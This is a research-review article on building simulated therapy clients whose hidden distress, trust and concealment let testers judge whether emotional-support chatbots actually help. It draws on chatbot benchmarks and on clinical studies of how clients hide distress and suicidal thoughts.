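# Simulated clients with hidden distress in tests of emotional-support chatbots

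## What a hidden state adds to a simulated client

Emotional-support chatbots talk with people who are anxious, lonely, grieving or stuck. Most current ones run on a large language model, which learns from large amounts of text to produce fluent replies. It is hard to find out whether these chatbots help anyone, because studies with real people are slow and expensive, and they expose people in distress to a chatbot of unknown quality. Researchers therefore do much of the testing with simulated clients. A simulated client (also called a simulated patient, user or seeker) is a second language model that plays a person seeking help. The chatbot being tested, called the supporter, sees only what the simulated client says.

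Some simulated clients have a hidden state, a record of the client's feelings, thoughts, trust or needs that changes during the conversation and that the supporter cannot see. Researchers add it because a chatbot can get a client to sound better without helping them much, and the transcript alone may not show the difference.

### The ordinary test

*MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025), designed with clinical psychologists, is a typical test without a hidden state. One language model plays the patient from a written profile of demographic details, personality and symptoms, plus a four-paragraph life story that leads up to why the patient is seeking help now. A second model, the supporter being tested, talks with the patient for several turns. A third, the model judge, reads the whole conversation and scores the supporter from 1 to 6 on five axes: clinical competence, professional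 conduct, how well it understands and adapts to the patient, the working relationship, and faults specific to AI, such as long-windedness. The supporter's final score is the average over all axes and conversations. All twelve models tested as supporters averaged below 4.

The patient's profile does not change during the conversation, so any benefit to the patient can show only in what the patient model writes. This may be enough to judge a supporter's technique, since a clinical supervisor reading a transcript has much the same evidence. The transcript is weaker evidence of whether the patient is better off.

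In an invented example, a man who has lost his job and is hiding it from his family writes to a chatbot, which could be Supporter A or Supporter B. Supporter A only reassures him that anyone would feel as he does, that losing a job doesn't lessen his worth, and that things will look up. Supporter B is kind to him too, but spends most of the conversation on how to tell his family, whom to tell first, and what he is afraid they will say. Either way, he ends the conversation with "thanks, I feel better".

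He may mean it both times, or he may be polite or tired. After talking to A, he still has to keep his secret at breakfast and doesn't know how to stop keeping it. Anyone who scores only his last message will count him as helped in both cases.

### How visible words mislead a scorer

Kim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement*, put numbers on this weakness. They gave two replies from help-seekers to a sentiment classifier, a model that scores how positive a text is. A perfunctory "Thank you" scored 0.758. A reply in which the seeker committed to a change, while admitting that it would not be easy, scored 0.583, and the team suspects that the admission pulled the number down. Their own test still leans on the same classifier. A conversation counts as complete when the simulated seeker ends it, or when the seeker's emotion score reaches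 0.6 together with an expression of gratitude. If both scores are on one scale, the perfunctory thanks would complete the conversation and the commitment to change would just miss. (Completion only stops the conversation. The team also grades the supporter's skills and counts the personal values that the seeker expresses, precisely because they distrust sentiment on its own.)

Replacing the classifier with a rubric helps somewhat. The top score for mood improvement in *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026) requires clear improvement and signs such as positive feedback, relief or active continuation of the conversation. The man's thanks would meet much of that requirement. Another scale in the rubric measures whether the user got something concrete to act on, so supporter B would probably score higher on the rubric as a whole, but might not on the mood scale.

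*User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws the distinction more explicitly. On two of its three benchmarks, GPT-4o plays both the client and the judge. The judge gets a description of the client's situation and the dialogue so far, and picks one of four verdicts: the patient feels worse, feels the same, feels better although the issue is not solved, or the issue has been solved. The last two are the important ones to tell apart, but the judge has only the description and the dialogue to go on. If the simulated client says that everything is fine now, no record shows whether it is.

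### Masking, resolution and soothing

Expressed distress is the distress a reader can find in the client's visible words. Surface sentiment is a score of expressed distress, whether from a classifier, a model or a human reader. A client is masking when its words show less distress than its hidden state records.

A client may mask distress without meaning to. *Words Caught in the Heart* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that people in therapy may feel distress before they can describe it coherently. Its simulator therefore varies a client's willingness to disclose separately from the ability to put an experience into words, so a client can come to understand a worry and still hesitate to discuss it. The man who has lost his job could be keeping his shame from the chatbot, or he might not yet have a word for it, and the two look alike in a transcript. Holding a feeling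 back also doesn't seem to get rid of it. In the daily-life data of *Social Support Predicts Differential Use, but not Differential Effectiveness, of Expressive Suppression*, hiding emotion was associated with more negative feeling, though people may also hide more when they feel worse.

Resolution means lasting relief of the underlying distress, or progress on what causes it. Both extend beyond the conversation. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for optimising language models for well-being, uses the term "long-horizon outcomes" for effects that can appear days or weeks after an interaction, such as less regret, steady progress towards a goal or better relationships. It also notes that discomfort can contribute to long-term well-being. Planning a hard conversation with one's family is a fair example, and a test that penalised every rise in distress would penalise supporter B for it.

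Evidence on lasting relief is poor even for real users. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) makes this point about AI support, citing a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials that found significant short-term effects on depression and anxiety but no significant long-term ones. Most of those trials reported no follow-up beyond eight weeks, which may partly explain why the meta-analysis found no significant long-term effects.

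Soothing without resolution means that expressed distress falls while the underlying distress or its cause remains. Soothing is not a fault in itself. *As Strong as We Are United* summarises the two-mode model, a psychological account of how people share emotions. In this model, comfort and validation work best early on and bring temporary relief, but reducing the impact of an upsetting event takes a listener who helps the person rethink what it means.

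*An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events* (Batenburg and Das, 2014) shows that a message can feel comforting without measurably reducing distress. The 115 participants, mostly students, spent fifteen minutes writing about a stressful event. Half wrote about their deepest emotions and half about the event's consequences and how they had coped. Each then received a comforting message, a message that praised their coping and spoke of learning from the experience, or no message. Participants found the comforting message more soothing and validating than the message about learning. Yet among those who had written about their emotions, negative feeling on a five-point scale averaged 2.35 after the comforting message, 2.19 after no message and 1.64 after the message about learning. The difference between the comforting message and no message was not statistically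 significant. Among those who had written about coping, the messages made no detectable difference.

This is good evidence that people can find a message soothing without becoming less distressed. It is weaker evidence for supporter B, because the study used a single message of each type and measured feelings right afterwards, and the more effective message offered no practical help.

### The test loop in symbols

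A hidden state turns the conversation into a loop with one private variable. Let $P$ be the client's profile and $D_{t-1}$ the dialogue before turn $t$, starting with the client's opening message. Let $h$ stand for hidden distress, with higher numbers for more distress and a starting value $h_0$ that the designer sets. One turn then runs as follows:

$$r_t = S(D_{t-1})$$

$$h_t = U(h_{t-1},\, r_t,\, D_{t-1},\, P)$$

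$$w_t = C(h_t,\, r_t,\, D_{t-1},\, P)$$

$$x_t = R(w_t)$$

The supporter $S$ responds to the dialogue with a reply $r_t$. The update rule $U$, which may be an instruction, a formula or a model's judgment, changes the hidden distress in response to that reply. The client model $C$ then produces the client's words $w_t$ from the new hidden distress and the dialogue, and a reader $R$ scores the distress expressed in those words as $x_t$. The reply and the client's words are added to the dialogue for the next turn, but the hidden distress $h_t$ never is, so the supporter cannot see it.

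If $h$ and $x$ share a scale, the client is masking at turn $t$ when $x_t < h_t$. In the simplest form of soothing without resolution, $x$ drops between the start and end of the conversation while $h$ hardly changes.

Published simulators fit this outline with variations. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses separate functions for $U$ and $C$. The first revises an emotion score and writes down the client's inner thoughts, and the second composes the reply from them. Unlike in the outline, a higher score means the client feels better, and the final score is the supporter's grade. This simulator needs no $x$. The hidden state in *EmoHarbor* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) consists of how the client interprets the situation, what the client feels and what the client wants from the conversation. The software keeps one memory of the dialogue alone for the supporter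 and another that adds the hidden states. *LifeSide* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) builds the gap between $h$ and $w$ directly into the client. Its client model first writes a hidden thought that contains the true intensity of the emotion and the underlying need, then filters it through personality and social etiquette into something the client would say aloud. The model judge later reads both the hidden thoughts and the conversation.

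What $h$ measures matters as much as how it changes. Xu and colleagues' third benchmark, which follows the design of Zhang and colleagues, uses an emotion value from 0 to 100. The instructions define it as engagement and affect, or roughly how invested the character is in the conversation and how much they are enjoying it. The value also depends on whether a reply serves the character's stated and hidden goals, so a supporter that offers empty comfort can score very low. In one conversation, a client caught up in a family conflict demanded a solution. A supporter that validated the client's anxiety finished on 8, and one that named concrete risks the client's brother would recognise finished on 59. Because the client had asked for a solution explicitly, a careful reader could have reached the same verdict from the transcript alone. The man who has lost his job makes no such request, and if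 his hidden goal is to hear that he is a decent person, supporter A may score very well.

A single number for distress also cannot show whether the cause of the distress remains. Supporter A might make the man feel better for an evening, so that both $h$ and $x$ fall, while his family still knows nothing. The hidden state therefore needs an entry for the cause as well as the feeling. The medical benchmark *MedConceal* (Han, Chan and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. It gives simulated patients private worries, such as a fear or a cost they cannot afford, and marks each one as hidden, revealed or addressed. When the task is to deal with a worry, the mark changes to "addressed" only after the worry has come out and the clinician has then responded to it well enough for several turns in a row. Polite thanks from the patient do not count. Even so, the mark describes what the clinician said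 about the worry, so the cause of an "addressed" worry, such as an unpaid bill, may remain.

### Feelings, variables and words

Feelings, the hidden state $h$ and words need to be kept apart, because "the client's distress fell" is easily read as a claim about a person. A real man who has lost his job has feelings, whether or not anyone measures them. In a simulator, $h$ is a number or a passage of text that a program stores and changes by a rule. Both the man and the simulator can produce words, which may follow from the feelings or from $h$ closely, loosely or hardly at all.

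How closely people's words match their feelings depends on the setting. *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion* (Munin, Ong and colleagues, 2025) compared counts and weightings of emotion words with people's own ratings of how they felt. In 193 short spoken stories about good and bad events, the two correlated at between 0.51 and 0.64 for overall positivity. The study also used two samples of conversations between strangers, each with well over a thousand transcripts of about half an hour, and no association with self-reported feeling held up in both. These people were getting acquainted rather than seeking help, and one rating may be a poor summary of half an hour's feelings. But a chat with a supporter is also a conversation, so the result is a reason to distrust $x$ on its own.

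The hidden state $h$ has no link to real feelings except the one its designer builds. Some evidence suggests that a simulated inner state can carry useful information. Ye and colleagues collected 183 conversations between people and five chatbots, had the people rate them, and asked model judges to predict the ratings. For one judge, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings of problem resolution was 0.35 from the dialogue alone, 0.49 with the person's profile added, and 0.57 with simulated inner states added as well. For mood improvement, the correlations were 0.43, 0.54 and 0.61. Gains on other qualities were uneven, and one judge got worse at predicting ratings of safety. The inner states were also a model's guesses from the dialogue, not participants' own reports. They helped the judge predict people's opinions of a chatbot, but this doesn't show that people had the feelings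 the model guessed.

A simulator with a hidden state raises two questions. The first is whether its design can register soothing without resolution, so that supporters A and B leave different records even when the man thanks them in the same words. The second is whether what it registers is true of people, since a designer chose the rule by which $h$ changes.

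## Clinical studies of how people conceal distress

Many real therapy clients hide their distress, as simulated clients do in chatbot tests. Matthew Blanchard and Barry Farber of Columbia University surveyed 547 therapy clients online for *Lying in psychotherapy* (2015), and 93% said they had lied to their therapist. Nearly three-quarters had lied about the therapy itself, for example by pretending to find it effective, typically to be polite or to avoid upsetting the therapist. The most common lie, admitted by 54%, was about how bad they felt, according to Refinery29's *We're Lying & Keeping Secrets From Our Therapists*.

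The 93% includes every client who had lied about any of the survey's 58 topics, even once. So most clients have masked at some point, but a designer can't tell from this figure how much masking to expect in one conversation.

### Secrets and things left unsaid

Clara Hill, a psychotherapy researcher at the University of Maryland, and her colleagues distinguished clients' secrets from thoughts that merely go unspoken in a session and may pass within a minute. Secrets are major experiences, facts or feelings that a client has not told the therapist and may keep hidden for years. *Client Concealment and Disclosure of Secrets in Outpatient Psychotherapy* (Baumann, 2014), a thesis that Hill supervised, reviews this work and the studies that followed.

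In 1993, Hill's team had 26 clients and their 23 therapists watch a video of one of their own sessions. The therapies were long, averaging 86 sessions. Twelve clients (46%) were keeping at least one secret, most often about sex and most often out of shame or embarrassment. Seventeen (65%) had left something unsaid in the session, and only 27% of therapists could tell whether their client had done so and roughly what it was. The sample was small and probably unrepresentative, because the team had invited 300 therapists and those who agreed may have chosen clients with whom therapy was going well.

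Anita Kelly's studies, which Baumann also reviews, counted only secrets relevant to the treatment. In 1998, 40% of 42 hospital outpatients were keeping such a secret. In a 2009 follow-up, 28% of 83 clients were, and their therapists could not tell which ones. Clients with a secret rated the working relationship lower (a correlation of −0.34). In all three studies, clients who had attended more sessions were no less likely to be keeping a secret.

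There is little good evidence that hiding things makes a client worse. In Kelly's first study, secret-keepers had fewer symptoms after controlling for how secretive they were in general, and the follow-up found no link with symptom change. In an earlier experiment by Regan and Hill, 24 volunteer clients saw trainee therapists, nearly all for six sessions, and listed after each session what they had not said. Clients who held back more emotions were more satisfied (correlation 0.54) and improved more (0.43), while those who held back more thoughts and behaviour were less satisfied (−0.54). Correlations from 24 pairs are unreliable, and Regan and Hill suggested that clients who withheld more emotion may have been exploring more of it. Even so, these studies give little support to a rule that raises a simulated client's hidden distress whenever the client masks it.

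All these figures depend on what people will admit to a researcher. Someone too ashamed to disclose distress to a therapist they have seen for two years may not report it on a questionnaire either, so the counts are best read as minimums.

### Denial of suicidal thoughts

*Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy* (Blanchard, 2017) reports that 31% of the 547 clients in the Columbia survey had at some time lied to a therapist about suicidal thoughts. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* reports on two larger online samples in the United States, of 2,011 and 2,499 people. Among those who had been suicidal, 38% in the first sample and 37% in the second had kept it from their clinician. Among those who had been depressed, 38% and 29% had hidden their depression.

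Hospital records partly avoid the problem of self-report because staff write them before anyone knows the outcome. Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs (2003), in *Clinical Correlates of Inpatient Suicide*, reviewed the charts of 76 patients who died by suicide in hospital or just after discharge. The charts of 50 patients recorded what they had last said about suicidal thoughts, and 78% of those 50 had denied having any. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that patients who deny suicidal thoughts are at higher risk than patients who admit them. Some of the denials may also have been true at the time, since most patients' symptoms fluctuated widely during their last week.

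The charts also record visible distress. In that week, 79% of the 76 patients had severe or extreme anxiety or agitation, and Busch and colleagues reproduce one case in which the notes mention pacing and hand-wringing alongside repeated denials. Berman, in *Risk factors proximate to suicide and suicide risk assessment*, likewise found anxiety or agitation in the records of most of 157 patients who died by suicide. A nurse can compare what a patient says with how the patient looks, but a chatbot that only reads text cannot, so a client who masks distress in text may be harder to read than these patients were.

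*Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours* (2023), a meta-analysis of 94 samples and just over a million people, estimates that 45.9% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviours tell someone. Its prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, runs from 12.3% to 81.8%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular group. The period a study asks about also matters, since people looking back over a lifetime have had longer to tell someone. Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues (2024), in *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults*, found that 75.6% of 1,074 adults who had ever had suicidal thoughts had told someone. For people whose thoughts or behaviours fell within the past month, the meta-analysis gives about 38%, according to Healthed's *Most people thinking about suicide don’t tell anyone*.

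Disclosure was less common among people who died by suicide than in community samples, which might suggest that people hide more as they get worse. But in the Dutch survey *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults*, 48% of 719 people with suicidal thoughts in the past year had told nobody, and the odds of telling nobody were about a third lower among those with severe distress. Patients interviewed for *Deterioration in mental health*, however, described hiding their symptoms as part of getting worse. The survey and interview findings are compatible because the survey compares different people at one time, while the interviews describe change within a person. Building a simulator requires evidence of change within a person, which is much scarcer.

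### What therapists notice

When a listener misses distress, the client may have hidden it or the listener may have failed to notice it. In *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (2005), Hannan and colleagues tested how often therapists miss it. Twenty experienced therapists and twenty trainees predicted which of their clients would end therapy worse off. Rousmaniere reports that they named three of 550 clients, and that 40 got worse. According to Lambert's *Top 10 Things Learned After Two Decades of Tracking Client Treatment Progress* (2016), the experienced therapists identified none of the 40 and the trainees identified one. Decision rules that compared each client's questionnaire scores with the expected course of treatment identified 85% by the third session.

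The comparison somewhat favoured the rules, because they used earlier scores on the questionnaire to predict later scores on the same form, which also defined who had got worse. The rules probably also raise many false alarms. In Lambert's later trials, similar methods flagged between 18% and more than 40% of clients, depending on the clinic. But when therapists received the alarms, deterioration among the flagged clients fell by between a third and two-thirds.

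The clients supplied the questionnaire scores themselves, so they were disclosing their decline on a form while their therapists failed to predict it. Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2009), in *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, studied this at a university counselling centre where clients filled in the same questionnaire before each session and therapists often scored it only afterwards. They picked 70 sessions at which the client's score was clearly worse than at intake. The therapist's notes recorded a decline in 15 of them (21%) and an improvement in two. Even among 41 sessions with a very large decline since the previous one, only 13 notes (32%) mentioned it. Therapists may have noticed more than they wrote down. Still, when Hatfield and colleagues asked 36 other therapists how they know that a client is getting worse, the most common answer was that the client tells them.

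A private questionnaire is about the closest a study of people can come to measuring a hidden state, but people are not always franker on a questionnaire than in an interview, or the reverse. Blanchard cites a study of 355 students at a college counselling centre in which 13.8% denied suicidal thoughts on the intake form and then admitted them when a counsellor carried out a full assessment. Hannan's result also suggests caution in blaming a chatbot for a low score against the hidden state. The chatbot may have overlooked distress that the client stated plainly, which is a different failure from being misled by a client who was masking it.

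### Suppression in the laboratory

Experiments, unlike surveys and charts, can separate the effects of hiding a feeling from the effects of having it, because the experimenter decides who hides. In 1993, Gross and Levenson showed people a film and told some of them to behave so that "a person watching you would not know you were feeling anything". Those people showed less emotion and moved less. Their heart rate fell, but they blinked more and other measures pointed to greater arousal. They felt just as much emotion as the people who simply watched.

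Gross and Levenson repeated the exercise in *Hiding feelings* (1997) with 180 women, who watched sad, neutral and amusing films. Half of them hid their reactions. Hiding raised cardiovascular arousal during the sad and amusing films but had no physiological effect during the neutral one, so the strain seems to come from holding back an emotion rather than from sitting still. Hiding also made the women feel less amused but not less sad, and Gross (2002), in *Emotion regulation*, reports that it does not reduce disgust or embarrassment either. Hiding a feeling apparently dampens pleasant emotions but not unpleasant ones.

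Another experiment that Gross reviews used a film of an amputation and added a group who tried to think about the film in a way that would leave them feeling nothing. Psychologists call this reappraisal. These viewers showed and felt less disgust, without the extra arousal. In the terms of the test loop, suppression lowers expressed distress $x$ and leaves hidden distress $h$ unchanged, while reappraisal lowers both. Both groups showed less disgust, but only the reappraisal group felt less, which is good human evidence for treating $x$ and $h$ as separate.

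*The Social Consequences of Expressive Suppression* (Butler, Egloff and colleagues, 2003) examined concealment in conversation. Pairs of unacquainted women discussed an upsetting topic. In the first of two studies, one woman in each pair was told to hide her feelings, reappraise the situation or act naturally. Her partner did not know about the instruction. Hiding disrupted the conversation and raised the partner's blood pressure more than the other two conditions did. In the second study, hiding raised both women's blood pressure, reduced rapport and made the woman who hid her feelings feel worse. That last result differs from the film experiments. Perhaps it is harder to hide a feeling from a person than from a camera, though one study is weak evidence. The social effects may also depend on culture. *Emotion regulation and culture* (2007) reports less responsive and more hostile behaviour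 when Americans with Western European values suppressed their emotions.

Gross also writes that people who hid their reactions while viewing slides later remembered less of what the experimenters had told them about each slide. If that carries over to support conversations, a man who is trying to seem fine may forget part of the advice he gets, such as a plan for telling his family.

The experimenters randomly assigned people to hide their feelings or not, which is fairly strong evidence that hiding caused these effects. But the participants were following an instruction for a short time, and they mostly held back facial expressions and gestures. The film experiments didn't involve hiding a real problem, such as a job loss, from a spouse, and a person typing to a chatbot doesn't need to control their face. The strain on the body and on the partner may not carry over to text at all.

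### Improvement that fades, and what ends concealment

There is little direct evidence on comfort that wears off. The clearest description is in the charts that Busch and colleagues read, in which patients seemed better, usually briefly, and then relapsed. On some wards the nurses decided when to give medication for anxiety, and they withheld it from a number of patients because reassurance had visibly calmed them. These patients became agitated again, often immediately, so the reassurance had soothed them without resolving their distress and had left them without medication. But these were very ill people in the last week of their lives, and Busch and colleagues do not count how often this happened.

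Lambert, drawing on experience with thousands of therapy clients, reports that those whose improvement lasts often improve suddenly and within the first five sessions. A simulator therefore should not treat every quick recovery as concealed distress, though Lambert doesn't give the share of early improvers who stayed well. Lambert also reports that clients rarely get worse before they get better. But the questionnaire behind that claim covers a week at a time, so a helpful conversation could still be painful while it lasts.

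In Baumann's own survey, clients disclosed secrets because they trusted the therapist and expected to benefit, and kept others back mainly out of shame. About half had told one secret and were still keeping another, so they presumably trusted the same therapist with one matter but not the other. A simulated client that opens up about everything once trust passes a single threshold fits this pattern poorly.

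Clients who hide suicidal thoughts often do so mainly because they fear what will happen if they disclose them. Blanchard asked 107 such clients for their reasons, and nearly three-quarters named practical consequences, above all being put in hospital against their will. Shame was the second most common reason. Of 64 who also described what would help, nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalisation were reduced. *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018) reports similar findings for 66 such clients. The fear has some basis. In a study of 128 survivors of self-inflicted gunshot wounds, summarised in Psychiatric News (2018), patients who denied a suicide attempt were far more likely to go home than into inpatient care, although some of those denials may have been true.

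Embarrassment, however, was the leading reason in the two large American samples, at just over 70% in each. Those respondents were explaining silence about abuse and sexual assault as well as depression and suicidality, so the reason for hiding probably varies with the subject, and the remedy may too. Asking directly seems to help with sexual topics, according to Love (2019), and it worked for the students who had denied suicidal thoughts on a form. The meta-analysis also found that disclosure was more common in online writing than in speech, which is encouraging for chatbots. Most of this evidence comes from what people say would make them open up, and few of these studies changed the therapist's behaviour and measured the effect.

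### Figures for a designer

A designer can take rough base rates from this work. Between about 30% and 45% of clients are hiding something that matters to their treatment, and a similar share of people who have been suicidal or depressed have hidden that from a clinician. These are shares of people, and it is a mistake to use them as chances per turn. If a simulated client masked with probability 0.4 at each turn, independently, then over ten turns the chance of masking at least once would be

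$$1 - 0.6^{10} \approx 0.994,$$

and nearly every client would be a masker. The same client would also drop the mask on most turns, whereas real secrets can outlast dozens of sessions. Masking should therefore attach to a client and a topic, and persist. *Secrets in Psychotherapy*, which followed 39 clients and their therapists and collected data after every session, found both concealing and disclosing a secret to be relatively infrequent.

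The evidence is also a reasonable guide to what simulated clients should hide and when they should disclose it. Clients hide sexual matters, failures, suicidal thoughts, how bad they feel and their doubts about the therapy. They are more likely to disclose when they trust the therapist, expect to benefit, are asked directly or have less fear of the consequences. The number of sessions had no clear effect in Hill's and Kelly's samples, but Blanchard lists shorter treatment among the predictors of non-disclosure, so it is unclear whether treatment length matters.

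None of these studies measured how hidden distress changes within a conversation. Hannan and Hatfield had one score per session, Busch and colleagues had a week of notes, and the suppression experiments compared group averages. Trust levels that annotators assign to counselling transcripts come closer to that timescale, but they are an outsider's interpretation of the client's words. There is also no figure for the usual size of the gap between $h$ and $x$, or for how long the effect of soothing lasts. If an update rule lowers distress by five points after a validating reply, the designer chose that number without such data.

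## Client profiles built on clinical models

Because they lack measurements of how distress changes within a conversation, several designers have based their simulated clients on the theories therapists use to understand real ones. Each simulated client has a hidden case description that covers what the client believes, what triggered the problem and what keeps it going. The supporter has to infer this from the client's words, much as a therapist would.

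### Patient-Ψ and the cognitive diagram

Wang, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *Patient-Ψ*, began this line of work with a simulated patient for trainee therapists to practise on. They built it around the cognitive conceptualization diagram, a form from cognitive behavioural therapy that links a person's beliefs to what they feel and do. The diagram has eight parts. For the man who has lost his job, an invented version might run:

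- relevant history: his father was out of work for years, and relatives mocked him for it
- core belief (a deep, general view of oneself): "I am a failure"
- intermediate belief (a rule that follows from the core belief): "if they find out, they'll stop respecting me"
- coping strategy: he leaves the house every morning as if for work
- situation: his wife asks how his day was
- automatic thought (a quick, unexamined reaction): "she knows"
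- emotion: shame
- behaviour: he changes the subject

To get realistic cases without using anyone's records, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo summarise transcripts of therapy sessions. Two clinical psychologists then created 106 new diagrams inspired by the summaries. Most of the diagrams (94) include a belief that one is helpless, while only 15 include a belief that one is worthless.

The psychologists also wrote instructions for six conversational styles: plain, upset, verbose, reserved, tangential and pleasing. The styles came from interviews with therapists and trainees, one of whom mentioned patients who say what they think the therapist wants to hear. GPT-4 receives the diagram, one style, and instructions to reveal deeper concerns gradually and never mention the diagram. The trainee talks with the simulated patient, fills in a blank diagram and compares it with the original.

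Twenty practising professionals and thirteen social work students each held two sessions with Patient-Ψ and two with a plain GPT-4 told only to play a patient with problems such as depression and anxiety. The professionals' average rating for resemblance to real patients was 1.3 on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour Patient-Ψ. One said that talking to plain GPT-4 was "almost like doing therapy with a therapist". Both groups also thought Patient-Ψ was better for training, but nobody measured whether the students' skills improved.

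This comparison doesn't show how much the diagram contributed, because plain GPT-4 also lacked the instructions on conversational style. The experts saw the largest advantage in conversational style (1.3) and the smallest in the unhelpful patterns of thought that the diagram describes (0.6), so the style instructions may explain much of the overall advantage.

The experts also rated how accurately each patient reflected its diagram, giving an average of 4.0 out of 5. GPT-4 then read the transcripts and chose the right automatic thought from five options 88% of the time, and the right coping strategy 93% of the time. Guessing would give 20%, though the wrong options came from other patients' diagrams, which made the task easier. These results suit training, where the trainee is supposed to work out the diagram, but they are a problem for a test of masking, because much of the hidden part had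 come out in a chat of about ten minutes.

One expert wanted the simulated patients to use more emotion words so that their feelings would be easier to read. Another, who works with people from prisons, said such patients tend not to use emotion words at all. A simulated client can therefore become less like a real person even as it matches its diagram more closely.

### Why a fixed profile is not a changing state

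Patient-Ψ has a profile $P$ but no update rule $U$ in the notation of the test loop, so any distress written into the profile stays at its starting level, with $h_t = h_0$ at every turn. The patient's replies still change, because GPT-4 receives a longer dialogue each turn and is instructed to open up gradually. But the patient's diagram is the same after an hour with supporter A as after an hour with supporter B. If he thanks them both, there is no difference in the stored values to distinguish the two cases.

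The patient's style is also fixed. Sabour, Ng and colleagues (2026) object in *PATIENTACT* that a "resistant" patient of this kind resists whether the therapist is kind or dismissive. The diagram is still a useful starting point, and *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) replaces the diagram's situation entry with counselling topics to build clients who resist.

### PatientAct and disclosure thresholds

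PatientAct, the simulator that Sabour and colleagues built, adds a changing variable for the client's trust in the therapist. It also starts from a different case description, the 5Ps formulation, which covers the presenting problem, the precipitating factors that set it off, the predisposing factors that made the person vulnerable, the perpetuating factors that keep it going, and the protective factors that help. Sabour and colleagues argue that the cognitive diagram leaves out how beliefs formed. This is a little unfair, because the diagram has a space for relevant history, but it has no space for a cycle that sustains the problem, such as the man's, in which each day of pretending brings relief and makes the truth harder to tell.

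A language model writes the profile, including the client's beliefs, triggers, ways of coping and expectations of the therapist. Part of the profile goes into the client model's instructions from the start. GPT-5.4 breaks the rest into memory items and gives each one a disclosure threshold, a set of topics that make it relevant, and a flag for whether raising it too early would cause discomfort. Thresholds are low for physical symptoms and high for painful childhood memories.

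Trust runs from 1.0, active refusal to take part, to 4.0, full openness, and starts at 2.5. When the supporter writes something, PatientAct goes through these steps:

1. It finds the memory items relevant to the message. Items whose thresholds are no higher than current trust become available to the client. Relevant items above current trust go on a blocked list if they carry the discomfort flag.
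2. It picks one of seven emotional reactions, such as understood, challenged or scared, and an intensity.
3. It picks one of eight behaviours, such as recounting events, exploring feelings or resisting.
4. If the behaviour is resistance, it picks one of seven forms, such as minimal talk, changing the subject, or compliance without engagement.
5. The client model writes the reply from these choices and the available items.
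6. A model judgment then leaves trust alone or moves it by 0.25 for a slight change or 0.5 for a significant one.

With $T$ for trust and $\theta_i$ for the threshold of item $i$, a relevant item is available when $T_{t-1} \ge \theta_i$, and after the reply

$$T_t = \min\bigl(4,\ \max(1,\ T_{t-1} + \Delta_t)\bigr), \qquad \Delta_t \in \{-0.5,\,-0.25,\,0,\,0.25,\,0.5\}.$$

Suppose the man's profile contains three invented items:

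| Memory item | Threshold | Discomfort flag |
|---|---|---|
| He wakes at four and can't get back to sleep | 2.0 | no |
| He thinks his family will stop respecting him if they find out | 3.0 | yes |
| At eleven he heard his mother call his father useless | 4.0 | yes |

Trust is at 2.5, and the supporter asks how the man is sleeping and what would happen if his family knew. All three items are relevant. The first is available, and the other two go on the blocked list. PatientAct picks "scared" at moderate intensity, then resistance, then a change of subject. The man says he is up at four most nights and asks whether sleeping tablets are any good. The supporter's question was reasonable, so trust stays at 2.5.

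The supporter now goes along with his change of subject. Under the update instructions, this is a reason for trust to rise, say from 2.5 to 2.75. After one more slight rise, to 3.0, he can say what he fears the next time his family comes up. Before he can talk about the childhood memory, trust needs six slight rises from 2.5, or three significant ones.

The client model is told to resist but is not given the text of blocked items, so it cannot leak them. Separate thresholds also suit clients like those in Baumann's survey, who told one secret and kept another. They work less well for suicidal thoughts, because a client can trust a therapist and still fear being hospitalized.

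Under the update instructions, an ordinary empathic reflection leaves trust unchanged, and a generic or scripted one lowers it. Supporter A could therefore reassure the man for an hour, and he might sound relieved, while trust stayed at 2.5 and his fear about his family stayed hidden. Supporter B might not do better, because trust also falls when a therapist uses a technique before the client has invited it, and B might start planning too soon.

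PatientAct also doesn't record whether the cause of a problem is gone. For example, at a trust level of 4.0, the man could tell the supporter everything and still lie when he goes home.

### Where the trust scale comes from

Sabour and colleagues took the scale from *Trust Modeling in Counseling Conversations* (Srivastava, Shaik and colleagues, 2025), which presents the MENTAL-TRUST dataset. Three linguists, working with mental health experts, gave a trust level to each thing the patient said in 212 counselling sessions, though the paper's breakdown adds up to only 167. The sessions are YouTube videos collected for *Speaker and Time-aware Joint Contextual Learning for Dialogue-act Classification in Counselling Conversations* (2021). Some may be demonstrations, and people who know a recording will be public may hold back more than they would in private.

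The annotators first used four levels, and their agreement score was only 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement. Adding half-levels and clearer rules about digression raised this to 0.77. They started every session at 2.5 because they had no evidence yet, so PatientAct's starting value is a convention rather than a finding about new clients.

Trust rose 342 times in the dataset and fell 162 times. The average rise was about 0.5 and the average fall slightly over 1.0. Sabour and colleagues say they adopt this asymmetry, but PatientAct's steps are the same size in both directions, and its largest fall is half the average fall in the data. Any asymmetry has to come from the model's judgment about when trust should rise or fall, which is informed by notes on the client's attachment style. In the real sessions, trust also typically stayed at one level for eight or nine utterances. At that pace, trust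 would change once or twice in a fifteen-turn conversation, and the man would almost never reveal his childhood memory.

The annotators judged trust by whether the patient shared personal matters, opened up about relevant concerns and stayed on topic. PatientAct then uses trust to decide whether the client opens up. Because openness was part of the definition of trust, the data can't show that trust causes openness, let alone that clients reveal beliefs at a trust level of 3.0 and childhood memories at 4.0. The annotators also couldn't see what a patient had left out. If the man talked fluently about pressure at work and never mentioned that he no longer had a job, they might well have rated his trust as high.

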